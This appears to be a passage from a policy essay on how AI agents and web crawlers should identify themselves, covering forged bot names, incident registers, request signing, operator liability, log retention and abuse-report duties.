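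Reputation scores and incident registers (public records of what agents have done wrong) are easier to corrupt. Suppose two bots each send a million requests, of which 10 from the first and 100 from the second are abusive. Impostors then send 5,000 abusive requests under the first bot's name because it is well known. A register that relies on claimed names would show 5,010 incidents for the first bot and 100 for the second, making the better bot look fifty times worse. If the register accepted only verified requests, and the check let through one forged request in a thousand, the totals would be about 15 and 100. The bots would then be ranked correctly, although a third of the first bot's incidents would still come from impostors.

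These figures are invented, but impostors do favour well-known names. A competitor could also damage a rival's record by sending a few thousand requests under its name, which costs almost nothing. A register should therefore keep unverified reports separate, even though it will miss genuine agents that offer no proof. Muse would have an almost clean record under this rule, because nearly all its visits look like Chrome's. A register would also have to show how much of an operator's traffic anyone can verify, so that operators can't improve their scores by staying anonymous.

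The most dangerous of these rules would hold a company liable for any request that uses its bot's name. If a law presumed that Anthropic was responsible for every request labelled ClaudeBot, Anthropic would have to prove, largely from its own records, that it didn't send the requests that credential scanners made under that name. The presumption would be fairer if it applied only to requests with a valid signature covering the whole request. Anthropic could still rebut it by showing that somebody had stolen its key, and the rule would give it a good reason to protect that key.

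Even then, courts or lawmakers would have to decide when the operator is responsible for what a user asked its agent to do. ZwillGen, another law firm, reads the Comet decision as suggesting that developers are not automatically responsible for their agents. Goldman thinks courts will look closely at how much a provider does to help its users, and expects inconsistent results and expensive defences.

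### The case for requiring identification

Rules can help sites detect forged requests even if only honest operators obey them. A missing signature is currently very weak evidence of forgery. If every large operator had to sign its agents' requests, an unsigned request in one of their names would almost certainly be forged, and sites could reject it without worrying about losing a customer.

When agents don't identify themselves, websites also have to pay to detect them. PPC Land reports that Amazon's engineers spent "significant time" separating Comet's fingerprint from those of ordinary customers, and Amazon puts its losses at well over $260,000. Perplexity could have labelled the Assistant's requests at almost no cost. A small shop that couldn't afford such an investigation would probably never find out that an agent had visited.

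The third benefit is that investigators know which company to ask for records.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, set out the main objection with Mozilla and others in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The brief opposes Amazon's use of hacking law, not identification itself, but much of its argument also applies to identification. A site that can recognise a tool can also block it for commercial reasons. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, so an agent that compares prices elsewhere is a competitor. EFF cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. Its other examples include journalists and researchers who test sites for discrimination. In one study, researchers used automated browsers to contact Airbnb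 hosts under different guests' names. A host who knew that a script was writing might well have answered differently.

Publishers have the opposite worry, and their trade group, the News/Media Alliance (2026), filed a brief supporting Amazon. Amazon, quoted by Constantin, compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. EFF would presumably answer that a browser works for the customer and doesn't need the business's permission. Each comparison fits some agents better than others. The argument for compulsory identification is stronger for agents that buy goods than for those that only read public prices, because a purchase commits the shop to a transaction.

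### Four duties that would help

The crawler draft that expired in October would have asked operators to publish their bots' IP addresses. A stricter duty would require them to list every address before using it and to announce changes, which Apple failed to do in August. If the lists were complete and websites kept their copies up to date, a bot claiming to belong to an operator but using an address not on its list would be strong evidence of forgery. Google and Bing used to object to publishing lists, but their objection is much weaker now that websites download lists automatically and often. The duty can't extend to agents that run on people's own computers.

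Meunier and Major's protocol makes signing practical but leaves it optional. Singh's concern for small operators and Rescorla and Barnes's concern about discrimination are both reasons not to require it of every bot. A law could start by requiring it of large operators and of agents that log in or pay. It could also accept anonymous credentials from agents that only read.

In its concept paper, NIST asks how organisations should record what their agents do, but it doesn't set a period for keeping the records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to document what its agent had done, so a log deleted after 30 days would have been useless. Services Australia received the report on day 83 and needed its own logs from June to check it. A six-month minimum would have been long enough for both organisations.

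The objection is privacy, since an operator's logs can reveal everything its users read. The operator could log less detail, for example only the time, the site and a hash of each request. A site could then submit a suspicious request and find out whether it matched a logged one, without the operator storing a readable history. The operator could still guess common pages and test them against the hashes, so it should mix a secret value into each hash and delete that value when the period ends.

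**Answering abuse reports.** The EU code gives copyright holders a contact for complaints, and Guerreiro and colleagues' agent card has a field for one. Site owners most need to know whether an operator's bot sent a particular request at a particular time, and neither measure guarantees a useful answer. An operator could usually answer yes or no without naming the user. Answering no would also help the operator, because it would clear its bot and warn other sites about an impostor.

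An operator might lie or search its records badly, so the duty needs a penalty for false answers and a way for a court or regulator to inspect the logs. Operators would also need protection from people who submit thousands of invented requests to learn where somebody's agent has been. An operator could require the site to prove it controls the domain in question, much as Cloudflare's system makes an operator prove it controls its keys.
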